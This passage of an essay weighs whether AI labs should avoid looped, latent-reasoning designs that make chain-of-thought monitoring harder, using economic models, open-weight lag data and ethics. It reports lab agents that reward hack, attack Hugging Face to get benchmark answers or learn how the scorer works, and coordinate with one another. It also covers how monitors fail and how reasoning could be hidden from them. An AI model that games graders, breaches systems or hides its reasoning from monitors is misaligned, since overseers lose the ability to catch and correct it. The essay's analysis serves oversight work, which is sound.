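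Frontier labs are also where AI systems are beginning to do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. These are internal measurements, and OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

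An agent that helps to train the next model could damage it in ways that are hard to find later. It does this work inside the lab, often before the public has access to any comparable system. The lab runs the agent, can read all of its reasoning and has a strong interest in catching sabotage, so a legible chain of thought is most useful here. It remains just as useful here if someone else releases an opaque model four months later.

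This case for restraint assumes that the frontier labs are holding back. Hashim describes reports about Astra which suggest that one of them, OpenAI, may have adopted looping while the strongest open-weight developers had not. If so, the benefits of restraint at the frontier depend on what the other labs do and how far OpenAI takes the technique.

### Three ways to add up safety

A public good is something that benefits everyone, including people who don't contribute to it. Economists usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of what each person provided. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is only one possibility. Let *x*ᵢ be the effort that developer *i* puts into safety, and *X* the level of safety that everyone gets. The three rules are:

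- summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the defence of a city to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can determine shared safety. If the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work, everyone's effort contributes to safety. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends only on the height there. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best builder.

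A summation model suits damage that accumulates across developers. If agents working for thousands of companies sometimes fake test results or leave flaws in software, each developer that makes its agents easier to monitor reduces the total damage, roughly in proportion to how much people use those agents.

The weakest-link rule fits a harm that any one capable system could cause and nobody could contain. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a list of weakest-link goods by the economist Scott Barrett, which includes eradicating a disease and securing nuclear materials. One country that leaves its uranium unguarded can defeat the efforts of all the others.

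The best-shot rule fits knowledge and some kinds of defence. If one lab learns from its models' reasoning how to detect scheming, it can publish the method for everyone. AI Impacts puts the technical problem of making advanced AI safe in this group, along with asteroid defence. It puts restraint in a race between countries in a separate "mutual restraint" group, for goods that depend on countries not doing something. The norm of legible reasoning is similar in form, but the same restraint can affect all three kinds of harm.

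Varian also worked out how much effort people would choose to make under each rule. In his model, developer *i* values a safe outcome at *v*ᵢ, pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort, and chooses *x*ᵢ to maximise

*P*(*X*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *P*(*X*) is the probability that the system stays safe. To get numbers, assume that *P*(*X*) = 1 − e^(−*X*). A developer acting alone keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it is worth. That happens when *v* × e^(−*x*) = *c*, which gives a probability of safety of 1 − *c*/*v*.

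Suppose that *v* is 20 times *c* for a frontier lab but only twice *c* for an open-weight follower. Alone, the lab would choose a 95% chance of safety and the follower 50%. Under summation or best shot, the lab makes all the effort and everyone gets a 95% chance. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets 50% at best, because the follower stops there and any extra effort by the lab is wasted. The lab then does best by matching the follower's low effort, which is the conclusion of the futility argument.

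Hirshleifer nonetheless found that the weakest-link rule makes people less likely to provide too little of a public good, because when one person's failure would ruin everything, nobody can leave their share to others. The best-shot rule makes the problem worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed the pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

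Varian showed that developers with identical costs and benefits would choose the socially best level of effort under the weakest-link rule. This result is less encouraging for AI because frontier labs that helped write the norm and open-weight developers that never joined it are unlikely to value monitoring equally. If their costs also differ, the developer with the highest cost determines the result, and each newcomer could have an even higher cost.

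The minimum is also too strict a rule for most of the harms that worry people. If either of two developers could cause a catastrophe, independently of the other, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate chances of causing one. With 10% for the lab and 30% for the follower, the total is 37%. If the lab cuts its own risk to 2%, the total falls to 31.4%, even though the follower hasn't changed. One failure is enough for disaster in this example, and the lab's restraint still helps. It becomes nearly worthless only if the follower is almost certain to fail. With a follower at 99%, the same restraint lowers the total from 99.1% to 99.02%.

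In a later correction to his paper, Hirshleifer gave a formula for cases between summation and weakest link:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

with the contributions ranked from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With weights that gradually fall, the least careful developer matters most but the others still count, which seems closer to the real situation with open-weight models. People who call restraint futile are in effect claiming that all the weights after the first are close to zero. That is plausible for an attack that nobody could contain, but not for sabotage inside a frontier lab, where that lab's own care matters most.

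### How far behind are the followers?

A careless developer is a weak link only once its models can do the harm in question, so it matters how long that takes. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI estimated the delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that model. The average gap was four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

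The test was generous to the open models. The researchers resampled the uncertain benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When they required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. The second reason matters most here, since the systems doing AI research inside a lab may be ones outsiders have never tested.

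AISI measured only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. AISI had previously measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

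| Measurement | What it tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | long simulated attacks | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

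The October figure is for GLM-5.3, which is newer than the model AISI tested. The cyber gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, although the two groups used different tests. AISI had warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps it saw in two closed models that April. A gap of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

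None of these studies measured how far opaque open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The looped open-weight models known by mid-2026 were small, so one that was both opaque and dangerous would probably arrive later than the table suggests, unless a leading open-weight developer adopted looping.

### What a four-month lead buys

Suppose a frontier lab's model can carry out a long network attack without help at month 0, and an opaque open-weight model can do the same at month 4. Defenders have a four-month lead because the open-weight model lags, and they would have it even if the lab's model were opaque. The lab's restraint ensures that somebody can read the reasoning of every system with this ability during those four months.

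As an illustration with invented rates, suppose an opaque system has a 2% chance each month of causing a serious incident that no monitor catches in time, and that readable reasoning cuts this to 0.5%. The table shows the expected number of incidents in the first year.

| Source of incidents | Lab stays legible | Lab becomes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's model, months 0 to 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Lab's model, months 4 to 12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
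| Follower's model, months 4 to 12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Restraint prevents 0.18 incidents, or 45% of the total, and two thirds of that benefit comes after the follower arrives. With ten such followers, there would be 1.66 incidents with restraint and 1.84 without it. The lab's restraint would still prevent 0.18 incidents, but only 10% of the total. So one side can be right about how much harm restraint prevents, and the other about how much remains.

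The example covers only models that misbehave on their own. For misuse, the main benefit of the lead is what AISI calls preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Four months is enough to repair many programs, but the Firefox study shows that publishing a repair can help attackers if it reaches users slowly.

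Some defenders adapt slowly. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Defenders without access to the best closed models may also need open ones. According to the same article, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it.

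The lab could also use the four months to study how its model reasons with the new ability, and tell others what to look for. But a warning sign in written reasoning would be of little use to someone monitoring a follower that doesn't write its reasoning down.

After month 4, the lead does nothing to contain the follower. Anyone who has the weights can keep them, and the lab's later discoveries can't add safeguards to those copies. If the lag stays the same, the follower will have the lab's month-8 abilities at month 12, and defenders will still be only four months ahead. If keeping the reasoning legible delays the lab's model by a month but doesn't delay the follower's, the lead shrinks to three months.

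### How much can restraint preserve?

The example also assumes that reading a model's CoT stays equally useful as models improve. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks that models can complete without a CoT has doubled about once a year. Their data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, so the trend began well before OpenAI's reported use of looping in Astra.

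The researchers tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and safety-related questions, such as reasoning about scheming. Some questions needed only a one-token answer, while others involved longer answers or several rounds of action. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

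The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the time a person would need with a calculator, pen and paper. They had recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The second was the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. They dropped questions that it never solved.

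For each model, they then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the difficulty. With human time *t*, a curve of this kind is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log *t*))),

where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the results. The model's horizon is the time at which the probability is 50%, which happens when *a* = *b* log *t*.

GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes of human work and a token horizon of 1,500 o3-mini reasoning tokens. The time horizon had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), and the token horizon every 437 days. The trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers left out any single model or used only questions with measured human times. Across subjects, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

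Ward and colleagues project a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, or almost 10 minutes by 2030 at the slow end of their confidence interval. They claim only that models could do this much reasoning without writing it down, not that models are hiding their reasoning. Some of the questions test factual recall, so better memory may account for part of the trend. On the other hand, forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may make it perform unusually badly, and a model could hide some reasoning in harmless-looking text.

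In their view, three minutes of thought may be enough for a model to guess that it is being tested or to decide whether to obey an instruction, but probably not to work out a long-term plan for gaining power or to decide to cooperate secretly with other copies of itself. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more subversion.

Models' abilities have grown faster with written reasoning than without it. In an earlier study of software tasks, METR found that the horizon with a CoT doubled every 182 days. At these rates, the horizon roughly quadruples in a year with a CoT and doubles without one. The hardest work that models can do therefore depends more and more on the CoT, which is good for monitoring AI research at the frontier. But a given harmful plan doesn't get harder as models improve, so sooner or later a model will be able to make it without writing out its reasoning.

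If a looped or other latent-reasoning design multiplies the silent horizon by *k*, then avoiding that design delays the loss of monitoring by about

373 × log₂ *k* days.

On this trend, the horizon doubles every year, so forgoing a design that doubled it would delay its growth by one year. The 8.6-fold jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in AISI's test of silent maths equals just over three years of growth, though looping probably accounts for only part of the jump.

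Astra's horizon in that test was 30.9 minutes, already longer than the 25 minutes Ward and colleagues project for 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of questions. However, AISI's figure of 3.6 minutes for Sol is close to the 3 minutes Ward and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, so the different questions may explain little of the gap.

If the yearly doubling continued from the projected 25 minutes, the horizon would reach four hours around 2033. Until then, models on this trend would usually have to write something down to carry out a plan that takes a person four hours to work out. Restraint on architecture could therefore keep longer plans visible to a monitor for several years, provided that what models wrote remained readable and honest. It can't expose decisions that take a person three minutes, because models can already make those without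 a CoT.

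## Does the spread of the method remove the labs' reasons to hold back?

Mostly it doesn't, because a frontier lab reads its models' reasoning to supervise them, and it needs to do that whatever other developers build. The spread of latent reasoning does weaken two other motives for restraint, the hope of setting an example and the wish not to start a race. It can also make restraint more expensive, because a rival that uses latent reasoning to cut its costs can undercut a lab that doesn't use it. A small model for laptops takes almost no business from a frontier lab, but another frontier lab's flagship could take a lot.

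### What labs use the reasoning for

A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task instead of doing the work, for example by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. OpenAI says it already uses CoT monitoring to detect reward hacking in its frontier models and misbehaviour in the agents it deploys internally. Rewarding cheating during training makes a lab's product worse, so the lab would want to catch it even if it didn't care about other people's safety.

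Readable reasoning also supports safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One such argument is that a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing some of it down. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report on several AI companies, lists this dependence on written reasoning as a key safeguard. A lab that gave it up would need another safeguard. *What is neuralese?*, an essay written the day after the leak about Astra, compares relying on interpretability instead to choosing someone for a high-stakes job by brain scan without an interview, which might work better one day but which nobody would do yet.

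The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed how useful reasoning text is to investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for the inquiry they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A record of actions shows which systems the agents entered, but often not why. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the break-in was an attempt to get the answers to a benchmark test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. To prevent a repeat, a lab worried about stolen answers would lock up its answer keys, while one worried about agents that study their graders would also re-examine what its training rewards. The investigators could also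 piece together how the agents reasoned about helping one another and whether they knew that people would object.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* reports that METR now wants future inquiries to examine how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months even with the chains of thought.

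The incident is weaker evidence that monitoring prevents harm. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July, so whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place did not stop it quickly. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that CoT monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting trouble in one transcript is a different task from raising useful alarms across millions.

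Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10 million runs are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Someone would have to pay for a closer look at all of them. Investigators who arrive after an attack don't have this problem, because they already know roughly where to look.

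OpenAI responded to the attack by putting significantly more computing power into CoT monitoring so that it could intervene sooner. This strongly suggests that it thinks the text is useful before an incident is over, not only afterwards. Its December 2025 study gives some support for this choice, since monitors improved faster with extra computing power when they could see the CoT.

### The price of readable reasoning

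OpenAI also tried to measure the monitorability tax in that study, using 13 evaluations that covered 24 test environments. Some change one thing in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

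OpenAI scored the monitors with a measure called g-mean². In its standard form, this is

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears).

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

In its experiment on the tax, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. Comparing models of equal ability, it found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could often replace a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

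The replacement uses more computing power. As a rough illustration, the computation needed to write an answer is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens and one with 100 billion writes 8,000, the smaller model needs

(100 × 8,000) / (400 × 1,000) = 2

times as much. The monitor also has eight times as much text to read, and the user probably waits longer.

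The tax can also include some lost capability. A lab willing to double its spending could instead have let the large model think for longer, and would have got slightly better answers that were harder to monitor. OpenAI describes the lost capability as small but gives no single figure for it in its summary. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend. It also tested the models' ability in the same fields it had trained them in, and did not account for waiting time in the comparison.

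Looping makes the opposite trade by using more computation before each token in the hope of needing fewer tokens. The OpenAI study made its models deeper and wider without looping them, so its results suggest only by analogy what a lab would give up by avoiding loops.

Labs may be able to reduce the tax. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the reply. This improved monitoring, and a lab would need to do it only when it wanted a closer look. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that encourages a CoT to retain information about the model's output. The training substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and it improved monitors' predictions on three benchmarks for models they had not altered in this way.

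Such repairs make readable reasoning easier to keep, but a lab that expects to repair the damage later will also worry less about adopting an opaque method. Training a model to write more informative text also doesn't guarantee that it will write down work it can do between tokens.

### What a lab gives up by not looping

Public estimates of how much training computation looping saves range from under a fifth in *SMELT* to at least half in the unnamed studies that Kahn cites. None comes from a frontier-scale model.

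*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes speculation based on a paper in which running a block twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that ratio, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. This would reduce parameter storage by 27.5%, but it wouldn't reduce computation. If the block were the whole model, the looped version would need 2 × 7.25 = 14.5 units of computation per token, against 10 for the ordinary one. A commenter on the post reads the Loopie results as a speed gain of about 30%, entirely from better use of memory, and calls this "pretty cool" but "not world-changing".

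*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on Astra's design, reports an even smaller benefit. Its author asked Anthropic's Fable model to estimate the gains in generations, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fable estimated that doubling the depth with loops would gain 0.03 of a generation, and doubling it with new layers 0.25. These figures are an AI system's guess and vary widely between tasks, so they deserve little weight.

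The modest estimates are better supported than the large ones. But even a small percentage of a frontier lab's computing bill is a lot of money, and a lab may value looping for benefits these estimates don't cover, such as faster answers.

### When a rival's choice should change the decision

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the spread of a latent-reasoning method could affect a lab. Suppose the lab gains *e* in efficiency and loses *m* in monitoring if it adopts the method. If a rival adopts it and the lab doesn't, the lab loses *d*, mostly in business. The lab estimates that the rival will adopt the method with probability *q*.

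Holding back costs the lab *qd* on average. Adopting gives it *e* − *m*, whatever the rival does. The lab therefore adopts if

*e* + *qd* > *m*.

With *e* = 3, *m* = 5 and *d* = 4, the lab's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0 | −4 |
| Lab adopts | −2 | −2 |

The threshold is *q* = (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. If the lab thinks its rival is more likely than not to adopt, it does better by adopting too.

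In this example, two identical labs would both prefer that neither adopt the method, and each would adopt it only out of fear that the other was about to. A false rumour could therefore do damage by raising *q*. Pachocki seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote in his reply to the leak that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", though he also had an obvious interest in calling the reporting confused.

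The spread of the method changes a lab's decision only when *m* lies between *e* and *e* + *d*, here between 3 and 7. A lab with *m* = 2 would adopt the method even if it had no rivals, and a lab with *m* = 8 would hold back even if it knew that its rival had adopted it.

A small open-weight model barely raises *d*. If the lab loses 0.2 to competition from it, *e* + *d* is only 3.2, and the lab holds back even though the open model already exists. If the lab instead loses 4 to a frontier rival, *e* + *d* is 7. When both compete with the lab, their effects add up, but the open model lowers the threshold for the frontier rival only from 0.5 to 0.45.

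Open developers and academics can have more influence through *e*. Published code and advice on stable training make the method easier to adopt. If that raised *e* from 3 to 4, the threshold would fall to 0.25. On these numbers, a small looped model influences the labs more by showing them how to use the method than by competing with them.

A fall in *m* would matter even more. OpenAI expects monitoring to keep getting harder, and it has advertised a job that includes preparing for "potential losses" of CoT monitorability. If the reasoning text becomes less informative for reasons unrelated to looping, a lab loses less by adopting an opaque method. In the example, once *m* drops below 3, the lab adopts the method even without pressure from rivals.

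### What an example is worth

The model treats the rival's decision as fixed, which leaves out the main reason to set an example. Suppose that the probability of the rival adopting is *q* if the lab holds back and rises to *q*′ if the lab adopts, and that the rival's opaque systems would do *s* worth of harm to everyone, including the lab. The lab should then adopt only if

*e* + *qd* > *m* + (*q*′ − *q*)*s*.

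With *q* = 0.6, the lab should adopt under the original rule, since 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 is more than 5. Suppose that adoption would raise the rival's probability to 0.9, and that *s* = 4. The right-hand side becomes 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, so the lab should hold back. If the rival is certain to adopt either way, *q*′ − *q* is zero and the lab's example of holding back has no value. Between these two cases, its value depends on how many developers are still undecided and watching.

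It also depends on whether anyone can recognise the example. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues that people find a flat prohibition easier to understand and enforce than a numerical limit, and that a vague limit is barely a taboo. An athlete who dopes only in training is less bad than one who also dopes on race day, but both have broken the rule. "No recurrence" would be a flat prohibition. After Astra, a lab that wants to set an example may have to defend a numerical limit on loops or layers instead, which outsiders can't easily check.

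A flat rule against loops would be clear, but it might forbid the wrong thing. *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody treated this growth as a breach. Under the rule, a lab could build an ordinary model with 240 layers but could not loop a 60-layer model twice. Sheffield and colleagues' measure of opaque serial depth avoids this problem, but it reopens the argument over where to set the limit.

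A lab can still avoid escalating the race after a frontier rival has adopted the method, even though it is too late to keep the race from starting. If the rival uses two loops, a lab that also uses two puts less pressure on other developers than one that uses eight.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

A lab can defend almost any step by saying that a competitor would take it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his cases, a scientist considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons and reasons that another scientist would take it if he refused.

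Glover separated this excuse from a similar one, that a person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit takes one bowl, each plainly harms someone. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, nobody notices what any single bandit took, but the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when it is too small to notice.

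The bean example works against a lab that calls its own part in weakening the norm negligible, but not against one that can truthfully say another company would have done the same damage. If a spare bandit would take any bean that another leaves, one bandit's refusal doesn't leave anyone with more food. Glover accepted that this excuse can sometimes be right about direct consequences, but he stressed side effects, including the effect of a refusal on other people.

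Bernard Williams had used a similar case two years earlier. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a weapons job or leave it to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Williams thought that if we judge the choice only by its outcomes, we miss something about George's integrity, because we treat his deepest commitments as just one more item to add up. That objection applies more strongly to the researchers who would build an opaque model than to the company that employs them.

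Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Neither makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but together they kill him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two labs that each cite the other's plans are in a similar position. But Parfit limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If an outside developer would cause the same catastrophe regardless, the frontier labs can't prevent it even together, and this argument doesn't apply to them.

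Shelly Kagan (2011) relied on probability instead. When harm comes in large steps, a person who probably makes no difference may still have a small chance of triggering a whole step. If the norm would collapse once enough frontier labs abandoned it, a lab that thinks its own departure has a 10% chance of causing the collapse should count a tenth of the resulting damage as a reason to stay. Julia Nefsky replied that some collective harms have no such steps. Nobody knows whether this norm would collapse suddenly or weaken gradually.

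The excuse that another lab would do it anyway is factually wrong for much of the harm at issue here. If Anthropic adopted an opaque design, its own research agents would become harder to supervise, which would not happen if only OpenAI adopted one. The excuse is more plausible for harm in the wider market, where customers who want a cheap agent can buy one from another company. Even there, if a rival would have followed a year later, the lab that moved first is responsible for a year of extra risk.

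### Predictions of a race after Astra

Several safety experts told Kahn they mainly feared that OpenAI had made the technique normal and that other companies would copy it and take it further. Astra's own reasoning worried them less. An opinion column in Mint made a similar point, saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had "fired the starting gun". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

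*What is neuralese?* predicts that companies will continue to full neuralese unless regulation or a staff revolt stops them. It reports that some safety and policy researchers worry that each step can look reasonable and comply with the letter of earlier commitments, while the steps together remove the safeguards. A softly worded norm could plausibly fail this way. But the essay also says that the benefits of neuralese have not been demonstrated, which makes it harder to explain why every company would pursue it.

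Raschka thinks the alarm is overstated. He argues that reusing layers does not suppress a visible CoT, and that the most plausible effect is that a looped model needs fewer written steps. A lab would get the same effect by using a larger ordinary model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the smaller Luna. He is right about the mechanism, but the comparison is only partly reassuring because it means ordinary scaling also erodes monitoring.

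*The Specter Of Neuralese* gives two reasons why labs might stop at a few loops. First, on a fixed budget, more computation per token means fewer tokens, so at some point adding another loop is no longer worthwhile. Second, models learn to reason in words partly from human writing, which has no comparable examples of reasoning through long sequences of hidden states. A better training method could remove the second obstacle but not the first.

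A short race therefore looks more likely than a long one. If two or three loops save money at frontier scale, rivals have a reason to use the same number. The published experiments give them little reason to go much further with present methods. People who expect a long race are counting on a discovery that makes many loops worthwhile, and a frontier lab that already runs a looped model is well placed to look for one.

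### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said

There is little public evidence of the other two labs' plans, and most of it is indirect. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report, relays TechCrunch's account of a claim in The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. This evidence is third-hand, and it doesn't show that either lab plans to use the technique, because a lab that took the norm seriously would also discuss it before rejecting it.

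According to URIBurner, every company that participated in METR's early 2026 review gave assurances about what its architecture did not allow. Those assurances described models of the time, months before Astra, and don't commit anyone to a future design. Both labs also belong, directly or through a parent company, to the Frontier Model Forum, which calls CoT monitoring "a fragile capability". OpenAI is a member too, which shows that membership predicts little.

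Google DeepMind's researchers have at least built a tool for making the decision. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warned that a change of architecture could destroy the opportunity to monitor. They wrote a prompt that lets a capable language model score a chain of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). They intend developers to use the scores to track how design decisions affect monitorability. The tool measures a model's normal behaviour and can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor. Its existence also doesn't show that Google DeepMind would reject a profitable design that scored badly.

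Anthropic's closest statement on this question is about AI development in general. The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* reports on a June 2026 essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. They wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

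A lab could use the same reasoning to justify looping, by arguing that a careful company has to stay ahead. But a company that declines to loop gives up one source of efficiency and can still improve its models in every other way, whereas pausing development stops its progress for as long as the pause lasts. If *SMELT*'s estimate is roughly right for frontier models, a company that didn't loop would lose the equivalent of at most about a fifth of its training computation.

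## What could slow the spread among researchers and open-weight developers?

Very little prevents researchers or open-weight developers from building models that reason in hidden states. The methods are public, and the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York don't require readable reasoning. Cost and modest results have probably slowed the spread more than any rule. Most of the measures proposed so far would make architectures more visible but not forbid any.

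### The case for publishing less

The simplest idea is for researchers to avoid working on latent reasoning. Biddulph (2025), in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, urged people at AI labs to argue against methods like Coconut, which had appeared just over a month earlier. He thought the labs had a business reason to listen, since a model that reasons in English is easier to train, evaluate and debug.

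Biddulph also considered looking for ways to make Coconut easier to interpret, but worried that a slightly more readable version would encourage labs to try a method they would otherwise have avoided. Public warnings carry a similar risk. Developers learned from the coverage of Astra that a frontier lab apparently thought looping was worth using, and the safety researchers who warned about it helped spread the news. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is probably small among specialists, who read the papers anyway.

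Restraint would also come late, since the methods behind Coconut and Huginn are already public. Researchers could still hold back results that might turn small demonstrations into large products, such as better recipes for scaling looped models or a way to train silent reasoning without written examples. But much of this work comes from companies such as Meta, Google and ByteDance, and a university group that kept quiet would lose the credit to others that published. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the active research field as a reason to expect a transition. As a reason to doubt one, it notes that no neuralese model works at scale despite significant effort.

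A few people think latent reasoning could help with safety. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that reading the chain of thought is already a poor way to catch scheming, and that heavy optimisation will probably make advanced models' reasoning uninterpretable anyway. The post adds that training a model to produce pleasing answers may distort its reasoning less when the reasoning doesn't look like an answer. This distortion is a real problem with written reasoning, but hidden states avoid it only because they are hard to read.

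A stronger defence of open work is that safety researchers need models to test. OpenAI has not confirmed how Astra works, so outsiders who want to know how looping affects monitoring have to use a public model or train their own. If nobody outside the frontier labs could build looped models, only the labs could check their own claims. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines looping's effect on monitoring. It cites a September 2026 post whose title reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than normal ones "in a setting".

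### Reading the hidden steps

Open models also let researchers practise decoding latent reasoning. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and its relative CODI, using GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with the latent steps removed, so there was no reason to interpret those steps. On grade-school maths, the models needed at least some of them.

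Dilgren and Wiegreffe read a latent step by treating the hidden state as if the model were about to turn it into a word, and listing the ten most likely tokens. One problem was to work out how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The most likely tokens for three of the latent steps were 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

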